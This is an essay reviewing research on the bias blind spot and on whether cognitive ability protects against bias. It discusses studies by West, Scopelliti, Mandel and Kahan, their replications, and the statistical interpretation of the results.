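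The most direct support comes from an experiment that tried to remove the blind spot. Some students read an article about how often people are unaware of what influences them, and others read an unrelated article. In what seemed to be a separate study, they then compared their own proneness to bias with their classmates'. Students who had read the unrelated article rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, as people usually do, but those who had read about unnoticed influences did not.

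This is good evidence that beliefs about introspection affect the ratings. But an article saying that people don't know their own minds also encourages readers to rate themselves as more biased, whether or not it improves their self-knowledge. Their average rating may have been accurate even though many individual ratings were still wrong. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, later found more support for a rival explanation based on how researchers word the questions.

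### A larger replication

The original surveys were small. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second one on three new groups, with plans published in advance. The table compares the results with the originals. "Failings" means procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy.

| Group rating themselves | People | Own bias | Others' bias | Own failings | Others' failings |
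|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, against average American | 24 | 5.31 | 6.75 | not asked | not asked |
| Stanford, against classmates | 30 | 5.05 | 5.85 | 5.68 | 5.05 |
| Hong Kong students | 45 | 5.60 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.49 |
| Americans online, first group | 303 | 4.64 | 5.78 | 5.35 | 5.87 |
| Americans online, second group | 621 | 4.69 | 6.48 | 5.52 | 6.25 |

The blind spot appeared again in the three new groups, where the gap for biases averaged 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 in the original. The Hong Kong students showed it even though they were taking a course that had taught them about biases in judgement.

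The result for failings did not replicate. Both American groups thought they were less prone than other people to failings such as procrastination, and Chandrashekar and colleagues think the original survey was too small to detect this. The gap between how people rated themselves and others was still clearly smaller for failings than for biases, as the introspection explanation predicts. But people evidently also claim to be less prone to faults they can hardly fail to notice, so difficulty in noticing a fault can't be the only reason for such claims.

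The researchers also found that people who believed more strongly in their own free will had larger blind spots. The correlations were modest, at about 0.17 to 0.22, and similar in size to the correlations with ability in the 2012 study.

### Senior scientists

Averages like these show that the blind spot is common, but not who has it most. *Biases in ecological research* (Zvereva and Kozlov, 2021) may be relevant here because it compared beginners with people at the top of a demanding profession. Its survey of ecologists received 308 responses from 40 countries. Respondents rated how much biases affected their own studies and other studies in their field. They called the effect negligible seven times as often for their own work as for other people's, and high just over a third as often.

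This gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones. Senior scientists more often said they were "very well" aware of biases, but early-career scientists recognized more kinds of bias and were more likely to mention blinding, in which researchers take measurements without knowing which result would support their hypothesis.

The gap was also twice as large among men as among women, and men made up most of the senior group but a minority of the early-career group. Gender can't explain the whole difference between the two groups, because the gap was larger among senior women than among early-career women, and about the same as among senior men. But only 26 senior women answered these questions. Zvereva and Kozlov suggest that self-esteem may grow with age, or that only very confident women reach senior posts.

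Seniority isn't a measure of cognitive ability, and the survey didn't test whether anyone's research was biased. A scientist with 30 years' practice may run more careful studies than her students. Scientists also chose whether to answer, and fewer than half of the 779 people who opened the survey submitted it.

Trying to be fair doesn't protect much against bias, though. Zvereva and Kozlov describe earlier work in which researchers measured insect damage to plants. When the researchers tried to be unbiased but knew which site the leaves came from, they recorded much more damage than when they didn't know. A scientist who remembers trying hard to be fair could sincerely rate the bias in such measurements as negligible.

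### The 2012 study

West and colleagues extended the study of the bias blind spot from social psychology to reasoning errors in which ability might be expected to matter. They described seven biases to 482 undergraduates at James Madison University in Virginia. The students rated how likely they were to commit each one and how likely the average student at their university was.

The biases included anchoring, base-rate neglect, outcome bias, framing effects and myside bias. Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common something is. For example, a person who hears that a man is shy and tidy may guess that he is a librarian, forgetting that there are far more salesmen than librarians. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Framing effects occur when people choose differently because the same options are described as gains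 or as losses. Myside bias is evaluating evidence in a way that favours one's own beliefs or group.

Students rated themselves as less prone than the average student to every bias. Those who claimed a large advantage on one bias also tended to claim one on others, which suggests that the ratings partly reflect students' general view of themselves as clear thinkers.

The researchers compared the size of each student's blind spot with four measures of what they called cognitive sophistication. Two were scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The other two were questionnaires about need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking) and actively open-minded thinking (willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view). In a short version of the open-minded thinking questionnaire that Mandel and colleagues used later, for example,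 people say whether they agree that one should disregard evidence that conflicts with one's established beliefs.

All four correlations were positive, ranging from 0.096 to 0.260, and none was likely to be due to chance. They would have been negative if sophistication protected people from the blind spot. In *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong thread about the study, a contributor counted 28 correlations between the four measures and the seven separate blind spots, of which 24 were positive and 17 were statistically significant.

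The weakest of the four overall correlations was with the Cognitive Reflection Test. It was almost the same in a second sample of about 260 people, at 0.102, but a correlation this weak could be due to chance in a sample of that size. The correlation with SAT scores was stronger and was significant at the 0.001 level. In a sample of 482, that requires a correlation of at least about 0.15, so it was between about 0.15 and 0.26.

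The next table shows what correlations of this size mean by comparing two students picked at random, one from the top quarter on ability and one from the bottom quarter. The calculation assumes that scores and blind spots both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Variation in blind spots it accounts for | Chance that the abler student has the larger blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 57% |
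| 0.20 | 4% | 64% |
| 0.26 | 7% | 68% |

At a typical correlation of 0.20, a student one standard deviation above average in ability has a blind spot 0.4 standard deviations larger than a student one standard deviation below average. In the replication's second American group, the average gap on the rating scale was 1.8 points out of a possible 8, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If ability had correlated with the gap at 0.20 there, the less able person would have had a gap of about 1.5 points and the abler one about 2.1. Both would claim to be clearly less biased than other people, but the abler one would claim a slightly larger difference.

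There is also some doubt about how much of this is due to ability. The students reported their own SAT scores, and Mandel and colleagues point out that errors in those reports could be related to the blind spot. A student who remembers her score as higher than it was may also underestimate her own bias. The two questionnaires are also self-descriptions, so it isn't surprising if people who call themselves open-minded also call themselves unbiased. Only the Cognitive Reflection Test measured students' performance during the study, and it had the weakest link to the blind spot, but it is very short, and luck on a short test weakens its correlation with anything else. Scopelliti and colleagues later used a different set of biases and found no consistent link between ability and the blind spot.

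A larger blind spot doesn't always mean that a person claims to be less biased. Suppose Nora and Omar both rate their own proneness to anchoring as 3, but Nora rates the average student's as 4 and Omar rates it as 5. Omar's blind spot is twice as large as Nora's, although they rated themselves the same. He may just have a lower opinion of other people's reasoning, or have read more about its flaws. Mandel and colleagues note that earlier studies of ability and the blind spot hadn't examined people's ratings of themselves and of others separately.

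### What *The New Yorker* got wrong

West and colleagues also gave the students problems that test for the biases themselves, including the redwood question. How students did on these problems was mostly unrelated to the size of their blind spots, both overall and for individual biases. For example, students who said they were as prone to anchoring as everyone else were apparently no better at resisting it than students who said they were less prone.

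Abler students did about as well as other students on most of the problems and better on a few. Jonah Lehrer confused the blind spot with bias itself when he reported in *The New Yorker* that they were more prone to error.

One of Lehrer's examples shows the confusion. To illustrate the biases in the study, he describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and asks when it covered half the lake. (The answer is 47 days, but 24 is tempting.) This question comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which West and colleagues used as a measure of sophistication. On this measure, students counted as sophisticated if they avoided such mistakes, so the study can hardly have found that sophisticated students were more prone to them.

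The misreading spread quickly, though sometimes only in part. Boing Boing's *Smart people are especially prone to stupid mistakes* (2012) repeated it in the headline, but the article itself says that smart people are no less prone to bias than anyone else and are prone to believing they are immune, which is much closer to what West and colleagues argued. It credits the idea to Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose book Lehrer was discussing, and warns about highly educated people who think nobody needs to check their intuitions.

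Chandrashekar and colleagues made the opposite mistake, citing the 2012 paper as having failed to find a link between ability and the blind spot, when it had found a weak positive one. The paper's title may partly explain this, since it says only that cognitive sophistication "does not attenuate" the blind spot. In the paper, West and colleagues also called it a conservative conclusion that ability gives no protection, and added that the correlations were, if anything, positive.

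### From a larger claim to a mistaken one

Abler students would be right to claim that they were less biased if it were true, so West and colleagues tried to rule out that possibility. They chose biases that Stanovich and West had earlier found to be unrelated to cognitive ability. When they checked this in the new samples with the redwood question and the other problems, they found very little sign that abler people were less biased. They reasoned that abler students were claiming an advantage they didn't have, and that their larger blind spot was therefore a larger error.

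West and colleagues considered whether the introspection explanation could account for this. If biases operate unconsciously, a clever person who looks for them will find no more than anybody else. That would explain why the blind spot doesn't shrink with ability, but they saw that it can't explain why the blind spot grows.

They preferred what they called the "justified rating" account. Able students have learned from years of schooling that they usually do better than others on tests of thinking. When a researcher describes base-rate neglect to them, it sounds like one more test of thinking, so they expect to do better on that too. The expectation is reasonable and would be correct for many biases, including most of those that psychologists have studied. It happens to be wrong for these ones. (One LessWrong contributor suggested testing this by adding to each description that smart people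 are just as likely to show the bias, and seeing whether the correlation disappears.)

On this account, the able student makes quite a small mistake. She doesn't know that anchoring affects people of high and low ability about equally, which hardly anybody outside psychology would know. She isn't any worse than others at seeing her own mental processes.

The argument also depends on ability making no difference to these biases, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the blind spot. The two samples answered nine bias questions between them. Students with higher SAT scores were reliably less biased on three of these: the outcome-bias question, the myside-bias question, and one of the two anchoring questions. West and colleagues discounted these effects because they accounted for very little of the variation. But ability also accounted for only a few per cent of the variation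 in the blind spot, and a single question is a poor measure of how prone someone is to a bias. Anchoring shows up only as a difference between groups, so detecting a modest effect of ability on it requires a large sample.

However, the students' claims didn't follow these differences. SAT scores were reliably related to the blind spot for four of the seven biases, but not for outcome bias or myside bias. Abler students therefore had some real advantage on these two biases, but didn't reliably claim a larger advantage than less able students did. This fits the idea that they relied on a general sense of being good at thinking, with little idea of which biases it would help them avoid.

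## Is the claim to be less biased a mistake?

West and colleagues concluded that more able students were wrong to claim they were less biased than other people. This conclusion could be mistaken. More able people may not have larger blind spots, or they may have them because they really are less biased.

Three years later, *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) cast doubt on the link itself. The researchers gave 661 American adults an online questionnaire they had written about 14 biases, most of them social ones such as stereotyping and going along with the crowd. About 85 per cent showed a clear blind spot, and only one person clearly showed the reverse. Among 248 people who reported their SAT scores from memory, the size of the blind spot correlated 0.10 with verbal scores, which could be chance, and −0.13 with maths scores. Among 101 people who took a 12-question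 Cognitive Reflection Test, the correlation was −0.23, so those who fell for more of the tempting wrong answers tended to have larger blind spots.

Mandel and colleagues thought the conflict might come from the choice of biases. They also distrusted self-reported SAT scores, so they tested people's ability directly. In their first experiment, 653 Canadians and Americans solved eight reasoning problems, such as continuing a series of numbers. They also rated themselves and the average survey respondent on seven of the 14 biases from the 2015 questionnaire. In the second experiment, 404 people solved ten problems and gave ratings on six biases, four of which were reasoning errors such as anchoring. The correlation between ability and the blind spot was 0.20 in both experiments. Actively open-minded thinking correlated with the blind spot at 0.16 and 0.19, and it predicted the blind spot even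 among people of the same ability.

The choice of biases can't explain the conflict, because the first experiment used the 2015 descriptions and still found a positive link. Chance may explain part of the conflict, since with 248 people a true correlation of 0.20 could easily come out as 0.10. Chance is less likely to explain the negative results for maths scores and the Cognitive Reflection Test, and Mandel and colleagues didn't use that test. Their evidence on the link is still the best, because they had more people and tested ability directly.

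### A blind spot without a mistake

Suppose researchers could measure people's anchoring bias on the same seven-point scale that people use to rate themselves, and that the average student's true score is 5.

| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| True proneness | 3 | 5 |
| Self-rating | 3 | 4 |
| True average | 5 | 5 |
| Rating of the average student | 5 | 4 |
| Blind spot | 2 | 0 |

Nora scores as having a large blind spot even though she judges both her own bias and other people's correctly. Omar scores as having none because his errors about himself and about everyone else cancel out.

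Anyone's blind spot is the sum of three parts:

blind spot = (true average − own true bias) + (own true bias − self-rating) + (rating of others − true average)

The three parts are a real advantage, an underestimate of one's own bias, and an overestimate of other people's. Nora's blind spot is 2 + 0 + 0, and Omar's is 0 + 1 − 1. Only the last two parts are errors. When more able people have larger blind spots, any of the three parts could be the cause, and each has quite different implications for how well those people know themselves.

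### One correlation, two different patterns

Mandel and colleagues couldn't separate all three parts, but they checked whether ability was related to people's ratings of themselves or of others. The answer was different in each experiment.

In the first, more able people rated themselves as less biased (a correlation of −0.17) and rated others about the same as everyone else did (−0.02). In the second, more able people rated others as more biased (0.20) and rated themselves about the same as everyone else did (0.01). The table shows ratings estimated from the published averages and correlations for people one standard deviation below and above average in ability.

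| | First experiment: less able | First experiment: abler | Second experiment: less able | Second experiment: abler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of self | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Rating of others | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Blind spot | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would think that the second experiment had repeated the first. Subtracting one rating from the other discards the information about which of them changed. If r is a correlation with ability and SD is a standard deviation, the correlation between ability and the blind spot is:

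(r for others × SD for others − r for self × SD for self) ÷ SD of the blind spot

For the first experiment this is (−0.02 × 0.97 + 0.17 × 1.27) ÷ 0.98, and for the second it is (0.20 × 1.13 − 0.01 × 1.28) ÷ 1.08. Both come to 0.20.

The two patterns need different explanations. According to the justified rating account, able students expect to do well on anything that sounds like a test of thinking. This fits the first experiment, in which abler people rated themselves as less biased. It fits the second less well, because abler and less able people there rated themselves as equally biased.

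The disagreement in the second experiment was about how biased the average respondent is. Less able people said 4.6 and more able people said 5.1, which can't both be right. People rated their own bias at 4.4 on average, which makes 4.6 look like the better estimate. But if people generally underrate their own bias, the true figure is higher than 4.4, and 5.1 may be closer to it.

Nobody knows why the patterns differed, because Mandel and colleagues changed several things at once. In the first experiment, people rated themselves on a bias and then immediately rated others on it. In the second, they first worked through problems designed to mislead them, then rated themselves and others in separate blocks with other tasks in between. More able people may have noticed that the problems were tricky and concluded that others would get them wrong, as people who solve the bat-and-ball problem tend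 to do. But they didn't rate themselves as less biased, which we would expect them to do if they also thought they had got the problems right.

Careless answering may also have contributed. Someone who clicks near the middle of the scale for every question gets a blind spot score close to zero, and probably does badly on the reasoning problems. The researchers removed people who failed simple attention checks, but these don't catch everyone. Careless answering would help explain why less able people in the second experiment rated others closer to the middle, but not why their self-ratings in the first experiment were further from the middle than those of more able people.

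### Testing people on the biases

In the second experiment, participants did one task for each of the six biases before the ratings. Everyone got one of two versions of each task, and the difference in responses between the two versions showed how strong the bias was.

The researchers tested anchoring with the redwood question. People who were first given the number 85 guessed 190 feet on average, while those given 1,000 guessed 845. To test outcome bias, they had people rate a doctor's decision to operate. The average rating was 5.8 out of 7 when the patient lived and 4.9 when the patient died, even though the operation was less risky in the version where the patient died. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. To test it, the researchers asked people whether conclusions followed logically. For example, one argument said that all mammals can walk and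 whales are mammals, so whales can walk. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. People accepted an average of 1.7 out of two arguments when the conclusions were believable and 0.4 out of two when they weren't, though in both cases exactly one argument was valid.

People with higher ability were less prone to all three of these biases. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the higher anchor raised guesses by about 750 feet among people one standard deviation below average in ability, and by about 560 feet among those one standard deviation above. The patient's death lowered ratings of the doctor by about 1.4 points in the lower-ability group and about 0.5 in the higher-ability group.

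Ability made no reliable difference to the other three biases: self-serving bias, the halo effect (letting one good quality colour your view of someone's other qualities) and the conjunction fallacy (thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone). But the reported averages for the last two run opposite to the biases. For example, people gave a woman called Linda a 44 per cent chance of being a bank teller and a 29 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller. Mandel and colleagues say that all six biases appeared, so the columns for these two may be mislabelled. If they aren't, people didn't show these two biases, and the lack of a link with ability tells us little.

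So more able people did have a real advantage on at least three of the biases. To test whether this explained their larger blind spots, the researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. For anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias, they found no sign that measured bias explained the link between ability and blind spot size. People with a larger blind spot for a particular bias also didn't show less of that bias, except for the halo effect, and one such result among six biases could easily be luck.

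Mandel and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that people with larger blind spots are simply less biased. I think their test was too weak for that, because they used only one task per bias, which is a poor measure of any one person. If only a fifth of the variation in people's answers came from lasting differences in how biased they were, they would have found at most about a fifth of the real effect, even if bias explained the whole link. With 404 people, they could easily have missed an effect that small.

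### A better measure of one bias

Scopelliti and colleagues had a stronger measure for one bias, the fundamental attribution error, which is blaming people's character for what their situation made them do. For example, someone who hears that a writer was paid to praise a politician may still assume that the writer admires the politician. After rating themselves and others on the 14 biases, 297 people read either a short article explaining this error or an unrelated one. They then answered nine questions that tested for the error.

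The researchers reported that the lesson worked less well for people with large blind spots, and suggested that these people resist correction. Their regression results are also consistent with a different explanation. The table gives the number of errors the regression predicts.

| Blind spot, in points | Errors out of 9 without the lesson | Errors out of 9 with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
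| 1.5 (about average) | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

(The paper describes the blind spot scores in this regression as centred on their average, but the numbers match the overall average of 4.2 errors only if they aren't.)

People who had the lesson made about 3.5 errors, whatever the size of their blind spot. Without the lesson, people with large blind spots made fewer errors than people with small ones, so the lesson helped them less. On this bias, the people who claimed the biggest advantage over others did have an advantage. You would expect the opposite if the blind spot were only a failure of self-knowledge. But the result covers only one bias, and careless participants could again have produced it by showing small blind spots and making many errors.

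The claim to be less biased may still lead people astray in other ways. In another of the 2015 studies, 178 people guessed the weight of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions, saw what they believed was another participant's guess, and could then change their own. On average, people with small blind spots moved 22 per cent of the way towards the other guess, and people with large ones moved 16 per cent. Someone with no reason to think they guess better than a stranger should move about halfway. Nearly everyone trusted their own guesses too much, and people with large blind spots did so slightly more.

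### Hearing about others, then rating them

Mandel and colleagues tested the introspection explanation by asking people how they made each rating. Pronin and Kugler had found that people said they relied more on introspection when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others.

This time, people said they relied more on general behaviour than on what was going on in the person's mind, both when judging themselves and when judging others. On a seven-point scale, they rated their reliance on behaviour at 4.67 for themselves and 4.80 for others, and their reliance on what was going on in the mind at 4.38 and 4.35. The difference between judging oneself and judging others was in the predicted direction but tiny. People who reported a larger difference had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.11), but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted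 for ability and open-minded thinking.

These results are weak evidence against introspection as the main cause. People may not know how they form such judgements, as the theory itself implies. The question about behaviour also asked whether the description fitted "people in general", even when participants were judging themselves. Someone who ignores her own behaviour, as the theory predicts, could still give a high answer.

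Mandel and colleagues preferred a third explanation, that the blind spot comes largely from the conversation between researcher and participant. The researcher tells Nora that psychologists have found that people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, then asks how much the average respondent does this. Nora has just heard the answer, so she gives a high rating. When the researcher asks about Nora herself, the information is less helpful, because a tendency most people have may not apply to her. She can therefore rate herself lower without misjudging her own mind.

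If this is right, most people should rate others above the middle of the scale, and they did. In the first experiment, 74 per cent rated others above the midpoint on average, compared with 50 per cent who rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78 and 62 per cent. Self-ratings should also vary more than ratings of others, because people rating themselves aren't simply repeating what they have read, and they did for every bias in both experiments.

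But the other explanations predict the same things. If people think they are less biased than others for any reason, fewer will rate themselves above the midpoint. Self-ratings should also vary more than ratings of the average respondent, even if everyone is accurate, because people differ in how biased they are but all rate the same average respondent.

Mandel and colleagues give the descriptions in full, and the wording allows a rougher check. In the first experiment, seven of the 14 descriptions say that "some people" show a tendency, and the other seven don't limit it this way. The description of in-group favouritism even says it affects everyone from doctors to taxi drivers. If participants were repeating what they had just read, they should have rated others higher on the seven biases described without that limit. The published ratings of others average 4.70 for those seven and 4.78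 for the "some people" ones. The biases differ in other ways too, so this isn't a proper test, but it doesn't support the idea that participants were repeating the descriptions.

Mandel and colleagues also point to the 2002 Stanford study, in which students rated a parent as about as biased as themselves. The researcher's general statement about people should have less effect on how the students rated someone they knew well. But the result also fits the simpler idea that people think well of their families.

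Researchers also disagree about how much of the blind spot comes from self-flattery. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots rated themselves higher than others did at using a computer mouse, but lower at hard things such as juggling. A general wish to look good should have raised both ratings. However, Cruz and Mata (2025), in *Motivated bias blind spot*, report that people admit to more or less bias depending on how desirable it is, which is hard to explain by conversation alone. A 2023 review by Pronin and Hazel, *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, attributes the blind spot both to self-esteem and to differences in how people perceive themselves and others.

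### Predicting a bias in the units that measure it

Asking people to reconsider their ratings doesn't show whether the ratings are right. In their first experiment, Mandel and colleagues asked participants how the most objective measures available would rate them, as Pronin and colleagues had asked Stanford students. About 58 per cent expected the same rating they had given themselves, and the rest were split fairly evenly between expecting a better one and a worse one. A score on the redwood question doesn't help much either, because it is in feet and the ratings run from "not at all" to "very much".

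In *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2023) solved this problem for one bias. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. The researchers asked participants to imagine reading 20 statements, then judging whether those 20 and 20 new ones were true. Participants predicted what percentage of each set they would call true, and what percentage another participant would. If Nora predicts 60 per cent for the repeated statements and 50 per cent for the new ones, her predicted bias is 10 percentage points. In the third experiment, 203 people came back two days later and did the task, so the researchers could measure their actual bias in the same units as their predictions.

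People underestimated the effect of repetition on others, and underestimated its effect on themselves even more. This difference was borderline when the researchers compared each person with another individual instead of with the group average. More than a third predicted that repetition wouldn't affect them at all.

On average, then, people who claimed to be less biased than others were wrong about themselves. They also underestimated how biased others were. The two errors partly cancelled out, as Omar's did, so the blind spot was smaller than their error about themselves.

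This study is also evidence against a purely conversational explanation, because the researchers never told participants that repetition makes people believe things. Nor did the blind spot depend on making people compare themselves with others. Across all three experiments, half of the 463 participants made their first prediction about themselves and half about somebody else, without knowing that a second prediction would follow. Those who started with themselves predicted an effect of 4 points, and those who started with another participant predicted 13. (In the first two experiments alone, the blind spot had narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.)

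The size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to how much repetition actually affected them (correlation 0.01). But with only 20 statements of each kind, chance could move a person's measured bias by about 16 points in either direction, which would hide a modest relationship.

Mattavelli and colleagues didn't test their participants' ability, but they cite De Keersmaecker and colleagues, who found that repetition sways people of high and low ability about equally. Adding a reasoning test to the design would therefore give a clear answer for this bias. If more able people predicted a smaller effect on themselves, as Mandel and colleagues' first experiment suggests, they would be less aware of their own bias than other people are of theirs. If they only predicted a larger effect on others, as the second suggests, their blind spots would be larger because they judged others more accurately.

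Researchers could do the same for anchoring. In the redwood task, people's guesses differed by 72 per cent of the distance between the two anchors. Researchers could give each person several dozen such questions, half with low anchors and half with high ones, and calculate a similar percentage for that person. Participants would predict their own percentage and the average for all participants.

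## Are abler people in fact less biased?

Someone who says she is less biased than other people may be right. West and colleagues treated abler students' claims to be less biased as mistakes because they thought ability made almost no difference to the biases in their study. The effect of ability has to be checked separately for each bias. In a well-known experiment on gun control, greater ability even seemed to make bias worse.

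### A table that is easy to misread

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of invented results. Some people read that the results came from a trial of a skin cream. Others read that they came from a comparison of cities that had and hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the gun problem with these counts:

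| | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share where crime went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants saw only the counts and had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely to have a rise or a fall in crime than cities without one. The last column shows that crime fell in a quarter of the cities with a ban and in only a sixth of the others, so these results favour the ban.

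The researchers chose numbers that make two common shortcuts fail. One is to look only at the top row, where 223 is far more than 75, and conclude that crime rises after a ban. This ignores what happened in cities without a ban. The other is to compare 223 with 107 in the first column, which ignores that more than twice as many cities had a ban as did not. Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

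For each problem, half of the participants saw the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. The right answer to the gun problem should therefore please supporters of a ban in one version and opponents in the other, although the arithmetic is the same in both.

### Numerate people and gun control

Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, using nine questions that included the three from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The average score was 3.7. More numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem, where 75 per cent of the top tenth (those with seven or more right answers) read the table correctly. Only 57 per cent of the top tenth did so on the gun problem.

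The next table shows how much numeracy helped on the gun problem, according to the researchers' statistical model. Each figure is the chance of a right answer for someone who got seven numeracy questions right, minus the chance for someone who got three right.

| | Right answer suits their politics | Right answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 points | +11 points |
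| Conservative Republicans | +21 points | +3 points |

Numeracy helped people find the right answer mostly when that answer suited their politics. People who got three numeracy questions right were 25 percentage points more likely to find the answer if it suited their politics than if it went against them. Among people who got seven right, the gap was 45 points. The most numerate people were therefore the most divided along party lines, although politics made no real difference to how anyone read the skin cream table.

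The researchers suggest this happens because people check an answer only when they dislike it. Suppose Nora supports gun control, and her first glance at the table suggests that the ban raised crime. She dislikes that answer, so she works out the proportions and finds that the ban cut crime. If her first glance had wrongly suggested that the ban cut crime, she would have stopped there. Omar, who agrees with her but is bad with numbers, would get the wrong answer in both cases.

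Kahan and colleagues call this rational for the individual. One voter's opinion of gun control has no effect on crime, but she could lose friends if she holds an opinion they reject.

Highly numerate people were no less accurate than others in any version. Bias here is the gap between two success rates, and theirs was larger because mainly one of those rates rose with numeracy. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 20-point difference between the 45-point and 25-point gaps has a margin of error of 16 points. Few people scored seven. If the top tenth divided evenly, only about 14 highly numerate people from each political side saw each version, so the result depends heavily on a curve fitted to everyone else.

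### The replications

Other researchers have mostly failed to find the same pattern. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people's politics affected how they read the data, but did not find that numeracy made this worse. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021 didn't reproduce the numeracy result either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), a later paper from the same group, 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines and other pandemic topics, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

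The original researchers responded to early failures to replicate their result by saying that a fair test needs a large sample of typical Americans. To meet this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had already agreed was good enough. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

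People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped about equally whether the answer suited them (0.111 on the researchers' scale) or not (0.110). If that scale measures numeracy in standard deviations, as the size of the figures suggests, an effect as large as the original one would be a difference of roughly 0.10. Stagnaro and colleagues found a difference of 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

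On gun control alone, the pattern ran in the opposite direction. Politics shifted the success rate by 19 points among the less numerate half and by 2 points among the more numerate half. This reversal could be due to chance, since only about 470 people were given the gun problem, slightly fewer than when Kahan and colleagues collected their data in 2013.

Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results, including Persson and colleagues'. A later study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, found that more numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two invented studies, but was inconclusive about whether numeracy changed how much their attitudes influenced them. I would no longer rely on the 2017 result as evidence that clever people are more biased. The finding that people lean towards the answer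 that suits their side has held up much better.

### Expecting an answer without wanting it

Even that lean may not come from wanting to protect one's side. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that swapping a study's result changes both whether the reader welcomes it and whether the reader expected it.

Suppose Nora and Omar now disagree about guns, and neither cares which of them is right. From what they have read over the years, Nora thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a study will favour a ban, and Omar thinks the chance is 20 per cent. When they glance at the table, it seems to both of them to count against the ban, but they know their first impressions of such tables are right only 70 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, Nora should still think it 63 per cent likely that the table favours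 the ban, and Omar 10 per cent, so they give opposite answers even though both are reasoning correctly.

Numerate people could split more for the same reason. They may have firmer expectations because they have read more about the subject, or they may recheck surprising results.

In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), the same three researchers ran three studies that took account of what people already believed about the facts. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but the effect was no larger among abler people. The effect of their earlier beliefs was larger among abler people, fairly consistently. (Stagnaro and colleagues didn't find this second pattern.)

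*Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by Tappin and colleagues, used a different design and reported results more favourable to abler people. The researchers asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true, such as a claim that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be correct two times in three. Later they rated each statement again. Someone who began at 50 per cent and saw TRUE should move to 67 per cent, and someone who began at 80 per cent and saw FALSE should also end at 67. The researchers could therefore compare each person's new belief with the one they should have held, whatever they believed at the start.

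In this study and a second one, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the correct belief. There was little sign that they skewed their beliefs towards their own party more than others did. However, the evidence in this experiment was a single word, which is hard to argue with, so it could hardly test whether clever people protect their opinions by finding faults in the evidence.

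But expectations can't fully explain partisan bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment that Tyler Hubeny and colleagues published in 2026. They gave over 600 Americans a sham personality test and assigned them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged claims about the two countries, for example that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. They more readily accepted claims that flattered their team, even though random assignment should have left the groups equally knowledgeable about both countries.

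### A dangerous car

Kahan's experiment concerns one kind of myside bias. Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who co-wrote the 2012 blind-spot study, had been testing for years whether intelligence protects people from myside bias.

In one of their experiments, American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Of these students, 78 per cent thought the United States should ban the car. Other students read the same statistic, correctly attributed to the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51 per cent of them thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent half of the students favoured their own country's car just as much as the other half did.

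Stanovich and West found the same thing with opinions people already held. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Across 15 such issues, the bias was never smaller among the abler students. When other researchers asked people to criticize flawed experiments, those with better verbal ability wrote better criticisms, but they were no more even-handed between results they liked and results they didn't.

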